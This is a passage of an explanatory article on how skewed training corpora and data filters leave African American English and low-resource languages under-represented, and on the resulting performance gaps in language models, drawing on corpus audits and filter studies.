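# How skewed training data make language technology work better for over-represented users

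## How language models learn from text and what makes a dataset skewed

Language technology is software that handles human speech or writing, such as chatbots, search engines, translation programs and speech recognisers. Nearly all of it learns from a training corpus, a large collection of text or recordings, and it tends to work better for people whose language resembles the language in the corpus. It can work better for one person than for another even when both live in the same country, grew up speaking English and ask the same question.

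Suppose one user writes Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most US publishers print, and another writes African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans use. Each asks a chatbot the same question in their own variety: if a series has 8 books and 10 movies, and you read 19 books and watched 61 movies, how many more movies than books does the series have? The answer is two, and the numbers read and watched are irrelevant. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on both versions. GPT-4o ignored the irrelevant numbers when the question was in SAE but not when it was in AAE.

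Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. In tests from late 2024, GPT-4o solved 83.2 per cent of the problems in Standard American English and 71.6 per cent in AAE. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found that every model family still did worse on AAE.

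### Dialects, standard varieties and low-resource languages

A dialect is a variety of a language that differs from other varieties in systematic ways. Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, extend the term to national varieties and the speech of social groups as well as of regions. The differences follow rules, which a speaker can break. In AAE, for example, "He be working" does not mean "He is working". The bare "be" marks something he does habitually, which SAE needs an adverb to express. AAE speakers can also leave out "is" where SAE requires it, and they use the auxiliary verb "finna" for what is about to happen. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, warn that a chatbot may accept "He be working" as valid but still explain it as a "relaxed" form of standard English, which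 gets the grammar wrong.

A standard variety owes its rank to its social position. Governments and schools favour it, which benefits its speakers. Some researchers call AAE African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL), and some call SAE White Mainstream English.

African American English (AAE) has its own rules and is not Standard American English with mistakes. Cleaning up the input is therefore not enough to make a model handle AAE well, because the model needs examples of AAE in its training corpus to learn those rules.

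A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text or speech, however many people speak it. According to Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, Swahili has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, whereas Welsh has far fewer speakers but extensive digital records. A dialect can also lack data when its language has plenty, as AAE does within English. Data for one dialect doesn't necessarily help with another. Joshi and colleagues cite the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese, whose speakers may not understand each other.

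### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts text. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fit the tokeniser to a corpus, so strings common in that corpus tend to become single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. In Yang's example, "building" may be one token, while the African American English spelling without the final "g" is split into three. If a provider charges by the token, the second spelling costs more.

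The model then takes the tokens in order and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that did come next. The penalty is called the loss. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model had given to the right answer: 0.69 if *p* was one half, about 3.0 if *p* was one in twenty. For a document, the loss is the average over its *n* predictions:

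loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(next token | the tokens before it)

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower this average across the corpus. The parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's predictions. The formula has no term for a speaker or a dialect. Every token in a document counts equally, so a language variety that supplies few of the corpus's tokens has little effect on the overall average.

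Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lin and colleagues' paired problems have the same content in SAE and AAE, but the average perplexity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 9.4 on the SAE versions and 17.5 on the AAE versions. This means the AAE wording was much harder for the model to predict.

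This first and largest phase of training is called pretraining. Its corpus may contain trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Then they collect human preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking them to mark the better one. In a common version of this method, a second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Speech recognisers usually learn from recordings paired with transcripts, but they also improve by reducing their average error over the training examples.

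### Four ways to skew a dataset

A corpus is skewed relative to some population, and for unequal service the relevant population is the system's users. A group is over-represented if its language makes up a larger share of the corpus than the group does of the users, and under-represented if the share is smaller. By this definition, even a perfect copy of the public web could be skewed, because the mix of people who write most of the web differs from the mix of people who use a chatbot.

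Skew can enter when developers gather the text. Most pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress that this archive is not a random sample of the internet. Its crawler started from a crowdsourced list of addresses in 2008, and it favours wikis, news sites and blogs and leans heavily towards English. The web itself is also skewed, because an active minority of its users produces most of the content.

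Filtering can skew a dataset. Raw web text is full of duplicates, spam and abuse, and developers discard much of it with data filters, which are rules or models used to select which documents to keep. One common filter uses a small model trained on Wikipedia and drops documents that the model predicts poorly. Ziems and colleagues point out that the remaining text will mostly be Standard American English (SAE) in the third person, in a neutral and fairly formal register. A filter intended only to remove junk may therefore remove a dialect as well.

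The people who label data also skew it. Peking University relied on 28 in-house annotators for one widely used set of preference data. A volunteer project called OpenAssistant drew more than 13,000 contributors, but Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of its annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26. The instructions annotators receive also affect their labels. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive. A model trained on such labels learns the annotators' interpretation of the dialect.

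Finally, developers choose training data based on how well the resulting models score on tests, so a skewed test can skew a corpus. In DataComp, a project for comparing training corpora, developers chose a quality filter because models trained on the text it kept scored higher on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Joshi and colleagues note that the questions in MMLU are in SAE. A filter that removed all AAE text would probably not lower a model's MMLU score, so developers could not detect the loss from that score.

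### Performance gaps, stereotyping and amplification

A performance gap is a difference in a system's accuracy, cost or usefulness between two groups of users. The AAE writer who gets a wrong count of movies belongs to the group that the system serves less well.

Stereotyping is a different fault, in which a system attaches a negative generalisation to a group. To test for it, the researchers in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) wrote 35 pairs of short texts with identical content in SAE and AAE. They had 19 models label the texts for qualities such as toxicity or anger, and compared how often the models answered "yes" for each version. In this setting, the AAE writer is not the person using the model and may never learn that it has read the text. The harm would be that someone else receives a worse judgement of the writer. Closing a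 performance gap would not necessarily fix this, because a model that parses a dialect perfectly can still associate it with anger.

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output or errors are more lopsided than its training data. For example, a corpus might use "is going to" in 90 of every 100 sentences about the near future and "finna" in the other 10. Even if a model learns those proportions exactly, it will produce "is going to" every time if it always writes the most likely continuation. A performance gap can occur without amplification, because a model that accurately reflects its corpus can still serve an under-represented group badly.

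Much of the research calls all of these things "bias". In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language technology. They found that the papers often gave vague motives and little or no reasoning about harm. The papers used "racial bias" to describe, among other things, software that placed African American names close to unpleasant words and software that scored tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive. The first concerns how software represents names, while the second concerns how it treats the people who write the tweets. About a fifth of the papers cited the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure it. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is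 harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

The objection is fair, and it also applies to performance gaps. A twelve-point gap on a test harms people only when it leaves them worse off, as when a student gets a wrong explanation or a customer has to rewrite every question in SAE to get a good answer. Researchers also classify these gaps differently. Blodgett and colleagues counted differences in system performance as representational harms, along with demeaning language. Ziems and colleagues put them in a separate class, quality-of-service harms, which may lead to demeaning portrayals or to lost jobs and services. The separate class is more useful for tracing causes, because poor service and demeaning language may have different sources in the data.

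### Early history of the claim

The argument that skewed data exclude people developed in NLP in the second half of the 2010s. For *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) searched the field's main archive for papers mentioning ethics and found three. They argued that every dataset reflects the people who produced it, and that the usual statistical methods assume all further language will be like the training sample. Models therefore work less well for people unlike those in the sample, which Hovy and Spruit called exclusion. They thought the remedy might be as simple as using less text from the over-represented group.

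*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) reports a larger test of language identifiers, the programs that decide which language a text is in, often before any other processing. One popular identifier, langid.py, had classified two AAE tweets as Danish with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. The researchers took 20,000 tweets, half with wording typical of African American neighbourhoods and half with wording typical of white ones, and grouped them by length because short messages are harder to identify. On tweets of five words or fewer, all four identifiers recognised English more often in the white-aligned half, by margins from 2.8 percentage points for langid.py to 19.7 for Twitter's own program. The gap mostly shrank to a few points on longer tweets, and it reversed for Twitter's program on the longest ones.

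An analyst who kept only the tweets that Twitter marked as English would undercount the shortest African American messages by 27 per cent relative to white ones. The tweets were a stand-in for African American English (AAE), chosen by statistical association with neighbourhoods, and some African Americans do not speak AAE while some people of other backgrounds do. Blodgett and O'Connor suspected that training on standard English was to blame, but they tested finished products and did not vary the training data.

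*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that size does not guarantee diversity, even in a corpus as large as the web. Internet access is uneven, crawlers reach only some of what people write, and filters remove more of it. At each stage, text from dominant groups is more likely to remain. The argument is sound, since a bigger sample from a skewed source is just as skewed, but it omits the effect of the absolute amount of text. One per cent of a huge corpus may be more text than the whole of a small one, so growth can improve service for an under-represented group even if its share stays the same and other groups are still better served.

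These works propose that skewed data cause a model to be skewed, and that a skewed model serves users unequally. Either step could be wrong. Rewriting a question in AAE might make it vaguer for any reader, in which case the corpus would not be the cause. Or the gap might arise in post-training, from the preferences of a few annotators, with pretraining contributing little. Paired questions cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lin and colleagues say they did not look deeply into causes, and Yang, who trained no models, could not identify when in training the disparity arises. To test the claim, researchers have to count whose language is in the corpora, change one group's share while holding the rest of the training fixed, and check whether users of the finished system notice a difference.

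## Whose language is in the training text

A corpus audit estimates how much of a training corpus comes from each group of speakers. Most audits start with Common Crawl because it is the starting point for most pretraining corpora.

### Languages and countries in Common Crawl

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) compared 30 languages' shares of the pages in an early 2026 crawl with their numbers of speakers. English made up 41 per cent of the pages, and none of the other 29 reached 6 per cent. The table shows ten of the 30 languages, and its last column divides each language's share by its number of speakers.

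| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 2.7 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

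Arabic has 37 times as many speakers as Czech but fewer pages. Tamil and Basque have equal shares of the pages, although about 85 million people speak Tamil and 750,000 speak Basque. English has by far the most pages, but Czech and Japanese have more per speaker, partly because the count of English speakers includes everyone who speaks it as a second language, and many of them write mostly in another language.

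A language can have a low share of the training text even when its speakers are active on the web. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is mostly in English, so much of what Tagalog speakers write there counts as English. A model trained on this text may answer many questions about the Philippines correctly and still write poor Tagalog.

The datasets developers share with one another are more lopsided by language than the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the web pages in Common Crawl with the data on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and data. In its figures, English accounts for 18.5 per cent of the world's speakers, 42.1 per cent of Common Crawl pages and 57.4 per cent of the Hugging Face data, excluding multilingual datasets. Chinese has 14.3 per cent of speakers but only 5.6 per cent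 of the pages and 1.0 per cent of the Hugging Face data. Arabic has 4.1 per cent of speakers, 0.7 per cent of the pages and 0.2 per cent of the Hugging Face data.

Common Crawl also publishes a breakdown by continent, based on web domains such as .jp or .br. In 2026 all African domains together supplied 0.61 per cent of pages, up from 0.48 per cent in 2019 but still less than the 0.90 per cent from Australia's .au alone. These figures are incomplete, because 45 per cent of pages are on .com and .net, which sites in any country can use. They also depend on how the crawler worked in a given year. The share of pages on .uk fell from 2.38 per cent in 2021 to 0.77 per cent in 2023, then recovered to 2.09 per cent in 2024, a swing too large and fast to plausibly reflect changes in the British web itself. The Brazilian and Australian domains moved in much the same way.

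The creation of datasets is even more unevenly distributed. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) cites an audit of public training data by Longpre and colleagues, who found that organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2 per cent of all tokens or hours of recording. They also found no significant improvement in relative coverage since 2013, even though the number of languages in the datasets had risen.

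One cause of this skew is uneven internet access, which Bender and colleagues pointed to. Common Crawl has begun asking speakers of other languages to help widen its coverage.

### Languages that the counts miss

The language shares for Common Crawl come from a program called CLD2, which detects the language of each page. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Assamese. The smallest shares are therefore the least certain. Common Crawl has since helped build CommonLID, a test of language identifiers that covers 109 languages.

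Better language identifiers will not help a variety that has no label. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) explain that data catalogues sort text by standard language codes, and researchers can hardly track a variety without one. They estimate that about 300,000 people in South Tyrol, Italy, speak and write its German dialects every day, but catalogues usually file this text under broader categories. Kurdish has codes and more than 40 million speakers, but its two largest varieties have only modest resources, and others, such as Hawrami and Zazaki, are almost absent from language technology. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their 30 languages because it has competing standards and scripts. Languages with the least settled spelling can therefore also be left out of studies that measure neglect.

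African American English (AAE) has a similar problem. Common Crawl's figures do not separate it from the rest of English, so the 41 per cent figure for English does not show how much AAE a model will be trained on.

### Searching for African American English

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American English (AAE). In RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind Meta's Llama, they found it in 0.007 per cent of documents, or about one in 14,000. The highest share was 0.18 per cent, in RedPajama-v2, a far larger pool of lightly filtered web text. C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl from 2020, had 0.07 per cent. The lowest share was 0.0009 per cent, or nine documents in a million, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. Deas and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because they could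 expect it to contain little everyday language of any kind.

They conclude that every corpus under-represents AAE relative to the US population. There is no exact count of people who write AAE, but even if they made up only 1 per cent of a chatbot's users, 0.18 per cent of documents would be less than a fifth of their share of users.

The counts are less certain. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAE when that was the most likely label according to a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and two colleagues built in 2016. The classifier estimates how closely a text's wording resembles that of tweets from African American neighbourhoods. Deas and colleagues searched eight corpora in full and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the other four, which were the largest.

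Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics then checked 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4, marking whether each had recognisable features of AAE. They agreed well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The annotators often disagreed with the classifier. They found features of African American English in 44.7 per cent of the texts that it had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 of being in that dialect. The rate fell as the score rose, to about 36 per cent for scores from 0.6 to 0.8, 30.9 per cent for scores from 0.8 to 0.9, and 23.0 per cent for scores above 0.9.

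Raising the classifier's threshold makes the sample less pure, although it normally does the opposite. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of artists, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had learned which words were common in tweets from certain neighbourhoods, so a page full of rappers' names could score very high without containing any AAE. Deas and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 to choose web texts for their later tests of data filters, so those texts may have included many such lists.

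Low scores were far more common than high ones. Weighting each rate by the number of C4 documents in its band gives an overall rate of about 42 per cent, so the classifier's count may be more than twice the true one. The classifier also misses some AAE, but the annotators read only texts it had selected, so their judgements do not measure how much. For example, a long news article that quotes two AAE speakers would probably count as Standard American English (SAE). The safest reading is that AAE is very rare in these corpora and that the percentages are rough.

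### Whether the speakers wrote it

A corpus could contain plenty of AAE and still poorly represent how AAE speakers write, for example if much of it were hip hop lyrics, which are easy to find online. Deas and colleagues searched the supposed AAE documents in C4 for runs of at least eight tokens that also appeared in a large collection of lyrics. They found such runs in 12 per cent of the documents, and in nearly 15 per cent when they included pages that C4's blocklist had removed. They regard these figures as minimums, because no collection of lyrics is complete. But eight tokens may be only five or six words, so some of the matches could be ordinary phrases.

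Lyrics are often real African American English (AAE), but they are also a performance, and few people phrase questions to a chatbot like song lyrics. A model trained on AAE mostly from songs may learn to associate it with a genre.

Other texts may not come from AAE speakers at all. Of the C4 texts in which the annotators found AAE features, they thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They believed that 70 per cent of these were not written by a human. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and social media posts in which companies used it to sell things. One advertisement included the phrase "Ball out by clicking the link below". The annotators also found a passage in Hawaiian Creole, a separate language that shares some features with AAE.

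Annotators can wrongly doubt that a text is genuine. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, readers judged 21 per cent of AAE texts written by people to be unnatural or probably not human. Some of the 51 per cent may therefore be genuine, though an error rate of that size would not explain all of it.

AAE grammar was also unevenly represented. A second classifier searched for 17 AAE constructions. In C4 before the blocklist was applied, leaving out "is" or "are" and using multiple negatives were among the most frequent, as they are in everyday AAE. Plurals without an "s", as in "five dollar", and sentences that open with a negative auxiliary, as in "Don't nobody know", were extremely rare, although both are fairly common among urban and rural AAE speakers. A model could get enough examples to learn some rules of the dialect but too few to learn others.

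The three annotators also rated 28.9 per cent of the AAE texts left in C4 as inappropriate for a model to produce, and 24.5 per cent as reinforcing stereotypes. These figures deserve little weight because agreement between the annotators was 0.19 on the first question and slightly below zero on the second. Three other people might have produced very different figures.

AAE is scarce in C4, and much of the text labelled as AAE is not authentic. The classifier gave that label to 280,604 documents. If 42 per cent of them have AAE features, and native speakers wrote 49 per cent of those, about 58,000 remain, or one in every 6,300 documents in C4. This figure is only an illustration, because the annotators read a sample weighted towards high scores. Trying to fix the shortage by collecting ten times as many documents with the same classifier would raise AAE's apparent share tenfold, but it would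 also bring in ten times as many lists of rappers and advertisements.

### Machine-made text in small languages

Much of the web text in small languages may come from translation software. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used corpus that covers 101 languages. About a million people speak Yiddish, a Germanic language usually written in Hebrew letters. Roughly 144,000 pages in the corpus are labelled as Yiddish.

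Only 42.2 per cent of the pages came from sources that Katz and colleagues could confirm as Yiddish. At least 29.8 per cent were machine translations, and 21.9 per cent were in Hebrew, which the language identifier had confused with Yiddish. The remaining 6 per cent or so were fragments, multilingual pages and small sites that the researchers had not catalogued. They looked for machine translations by searching for web addresses with a Yiddish language code that marked the page as one of many automatic versions of the same site. They then ran a second language identifier and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand. These checks are stronger evidence than a reader's impression that a text sounds odd, but they would miss a machine translation that stood alone on an ordinary site.

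mC4 has more than twice as many pages labelled Yiddish as pages confirmed to be Yiddish, and some of the labelled pages are in Hebrew. More Yiddish text existed outside the web. Katz and colleagues obtained 723 million words from about 12,000 digitised books at the Yiddish Book Center, compared with about 300 million words in all the mC4 pages labelled Yiddish, including the Hebrew ones.

Yiddish may be an unusually bad case. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a newer multilingual web corpus, fluent speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents each. Wrong language labels were rare except in Bosnian, where most of the texts were in Serbian, and Asturian, where many were in Spanish. In both cases, as with Yiddish and Hebrew, text in a larger language had been mislabelled as a smaller one that looks similar. The amount of unnatural text, including obvious machine translation, varied widely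 between languages, and the inspectors did not always apply the same standard.

English increasingly has a similar problem. Its 41 per cent share of pages overstates how much English people have written, because language models wrote or edited some of those pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and used labelled texts and pages from before 2022 to correct for the detectors' errors. They estimate that language models had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of pages by August 2026, and that this share was rising by 8 percentage points a year. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and higher on sites with few links to them, such as those of small businesses and clubs (27.5 per cent), than on the most central sites (11.6 per cent). The estimate does not separate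 pages that a model wrote from pages where it only edited a person's draft.

### From a small share to worse service

These audits all cover corpora that researchers can download. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that developers of proprietary models have stopped disclosing what their training data contain. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, and relied partly on open corpora designed to imitate commercial ones. If a company adds licensed books or transcripts of speech, a group's share of its training text could be higher or lower than in any public corpus.

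Developers can also change the proportions of languages before training. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, drew on FineWeb-2, a non-English web corpus with 62.7 million documents in Czech and 57.8 million in Standard Arabic. For these and 18 other languages with plenty of text, its developers kept only the 10 or 33 per cent of documents with the best quality scores. For the other languages, they chose documents at random. How much text a corpus has in a language is therefore only a rough guide to how much of it a model was trained on.

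A language's share of web text predicts how well models translate it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, so a rise in share from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent goes with about the same improvement as a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Low-resource languages scored much lower, but the gap has been narrowing with successive models.

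This correlation cannot separate the effects of text and attention, because languages with many web pages also tend to get more funding and better tests. Korean and Arabic have smaller shares than Czech, but Burkert and colleagues put them in their top tier because every major laboratory gives them dedicated post-training and evaluation. That extra work might make up for some of the missing text.

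The link is weaker still for AAE, because Deas and colleagues audited text and did not test how well models trained on it served AAE speakers. The classifier labelled about 3.1 million documents as AAE in Dolma, one of their 12 corpora. That is 0.12 per cent of the corpus, but a model could learn a good deal from that many documents, even after the false matches are removed. AAE also shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with SAE, so a model can apply much of what it learns from one to the other, whereas Tamil has no close relative with a share of the web like English's 41 per cent.

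## What data filters remove and what they let through

A group's share of a corpus depends on both what people write and what developers discard. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with its source, the raw Common Crawl data from April 2019. The crawl held 1.1 billion English pages with 1.4 trillion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages with 156 billion tokens. Filtering removed about two-thirds of the pages and nearly nine-tenths of the text.

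### The steps of filtering

Filtering usually starts with a language identifier. C4's developers kept a page only if the identifier gave it a probability of at least 0.99 of being English. Blodgett and O'Connor found that such programs fail to recognize English more often in short African American messages, so this strict threshold probably removes a larger fraction of pages in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE).

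C4's developers used simple rules to delete lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. Such rules remove menus and buttons, but they also remove lyrics, chat and other writing without closing punctuation.

A blocklist drops every page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A toxicity classifier uses all the words in a text to estimate the probability that it is abusive, and developers drop the text if that probability passes a threshold, often 0.8. A quality filter scores how closely each page resembles writing that the developers consider good, and they keep the pages with the highest scores.

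Few corpora go through every step, and C4's developers stopped at the blocklist. When developers combine filters, the losses compound. If a blocklist keeps 60 per cent of a group's pages and a quality filter keeps 10 per cent of those, 6 per cent remain.

### How a quality filter is built

OpenAI selected web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a quality filter that several later projects imitated. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. Their positive examples were 240 million words, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Their negative examples were 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word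 or short phrase a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ measures how often phrase *i* occurs on the page, wᵢ is the weight of that phrase, and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of phrases typical of the positive examples and lowers the weights of phrases typical of the negative ones. The finished filter classified text correctly 91.7 per cent of the time.

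The score estimates how likely a page is to have come from the reference collections. No one judges whether a page is useful, and training labels every page in the random sample as bad, even the good ones. A clear explanation of how to fix a boiler, written in AAE on a forum, could score low simply because its wording is unlike Wikipedia's. The reference collections are also skewed. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of the sites supply 75 per cent of the documents, and the biggest contributors are British and American news outlets.

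Newer quality filters use a large language model to score pages. The developers of FineWeb-Edu had Meta's Llama 3 score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores, ran it on the whole corpus and kept pages that scored at least 3. Because the instructions given to Llama describe the content of a good page, these scores should depend less on style than those of older filters.

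Filters that score web pages for educational value depend to some extent on writing style, so the same facts can pass or fail depending on their wording. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar filters rose by about 0.4. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to a pass. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a rewrite can make a muddled page clearer.

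### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4's blocklist began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases. A mistake there removes one suggestion, but C4 discards a whole page if it contains a single listed word. The list removed about 30 million pages, which was 8 per cent of the pages left after the other filters but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

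Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by wording. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

They also labelled pages by dialect, using the same tweet-based classifier that Deas and colleagues later used. The blocklist had removed 42 per cent of the pages labelled as AAE, 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. One of the listed words is a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

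That classifier makes many mistakes, so the 42 per cent is uncertain. Later counts by Deas and colleagues make it unlikely that explicit song lyrics account for most of it. They found 447,032 AAE documents before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37 per cent. Nearly 15 per cent of the documents contained lyrics before the blocklist and 12 per cent after it, which implies that the list removed about half of the documents with lyrics and about 35 per cent of the rest. Even if the lyrics search missed many songs, the loss among documents without lyrics was probably well above the 6.2 per cent for white-aligned English.

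The blocklist also changed which features of AAE grammar remained in the data. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", for example, became far less common. Some of the language the list was meant to catch still got through because writers had replaced letters with asterisks or changed the spelling.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be harmless. Although most of the sample was the kind of text the developers wanted to remove, Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web text because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where.

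### Whose writing scores as high quality

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this test because they offer the same kind of writing from many different places. The researchers matched the schools to census data and compared the filter's average scores across 968 of them.

Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas. Each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where the share of local adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where local homes were worth twice as much. These factors often occur together, so the gap between a rich city suburb and a poor rural district could be considerable. But all the factors combined explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools,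 and they describe the area rather than the student who wrote the article.

The subject of an article mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The comparison between schools did not take subject into account, so some of the advantage of richer schools may come from what their students write about.

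The scores also measured other kinds of quality poorly. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as high as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. A developer might have good reasons to want more news and fewer poems, but this filter would not help them pick out accurate news.

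### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues tested dialect directly, rather than through school newspapers, by scoring web texts with 16 filters, including a language identifier, a toxicity classifier and many kinds of quality filter. The texts came from RedPajama-v2. The tweet-based classifier had rated half of them at least 80 per cent likely to be AAE and the other half at least 80 per cent likely to be SAE. Because the filters use different scales, the researchers converted each score into standard deviations above or below that filter's average.

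Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average, so they were more likely to remove AAE than SAE. Deas and colleagues name two of the three exceptions, the Wikipedia-likeness filter from the original RedPajama and a DataComp filter that separates Wikipedia from ordinary web pages. Both use Wikipedia as their example of good writing. These exceptions are surprising because Ziems and colleagues argue that such filters mainly preserve standard English. One possible reason is that the AAE texts probably included many that the classifier had wrongly labeled as AAE, such as lists of musicians' names, which may look more like an encyclopedia than a typical web page.

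The false matches also weaken the main result, because some of the 13 filters may have given low scores to lists of search terms, which any developer would want to remove. Length could also have affected the scores, since the AAE texts averaged 510 words and the SAE texts 785, and at least the GPT-3 filter gives longer texts higher scores.

A second test used AAE from known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. This suggests that genre strongly affects the scores, and that everyday AAE may score higher than the web samples imply. However, the test had no matching SAE texts, so it cannot show whether a conversation in AAE scores as well as the same conversation in SAE. Running the filters on parallel text, such as the paired problems that Lin and colleagues commissioned, would allow that comparison.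 Such transcripts are also rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects AAE's share of a corpus more than filtering does.

Filters that use large language models did no better in the first test. The 16 filters included FineWeb-Edu; AskLLM, which prompts a model to rate each text; and QuRating, which rates texts on four criteria. The total of 16 implies that each QuRating criterion was counted as a separate filter, which makes six of this type. At least five of the six gave AAE lower scores, since two of the three exceptions were filters based on Wikipedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's more recent test covered style and subject but did not compare dialects.

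### Filters that disagree about harm

Developers often describe filtering as a safety measure. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. Recent reports tended to give less information about these approaches, and the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any such filtering. Dolma's developers were unusual in checking their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

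Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five Common Crawl samples of about 103,000 documents each. They looked for mentions of people whose gender and origin they could find in a database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. They use "postcolonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men (% removed) | Postcolonial men (% removed) | Western women (% removed) | Postcolonial women (% removed) |
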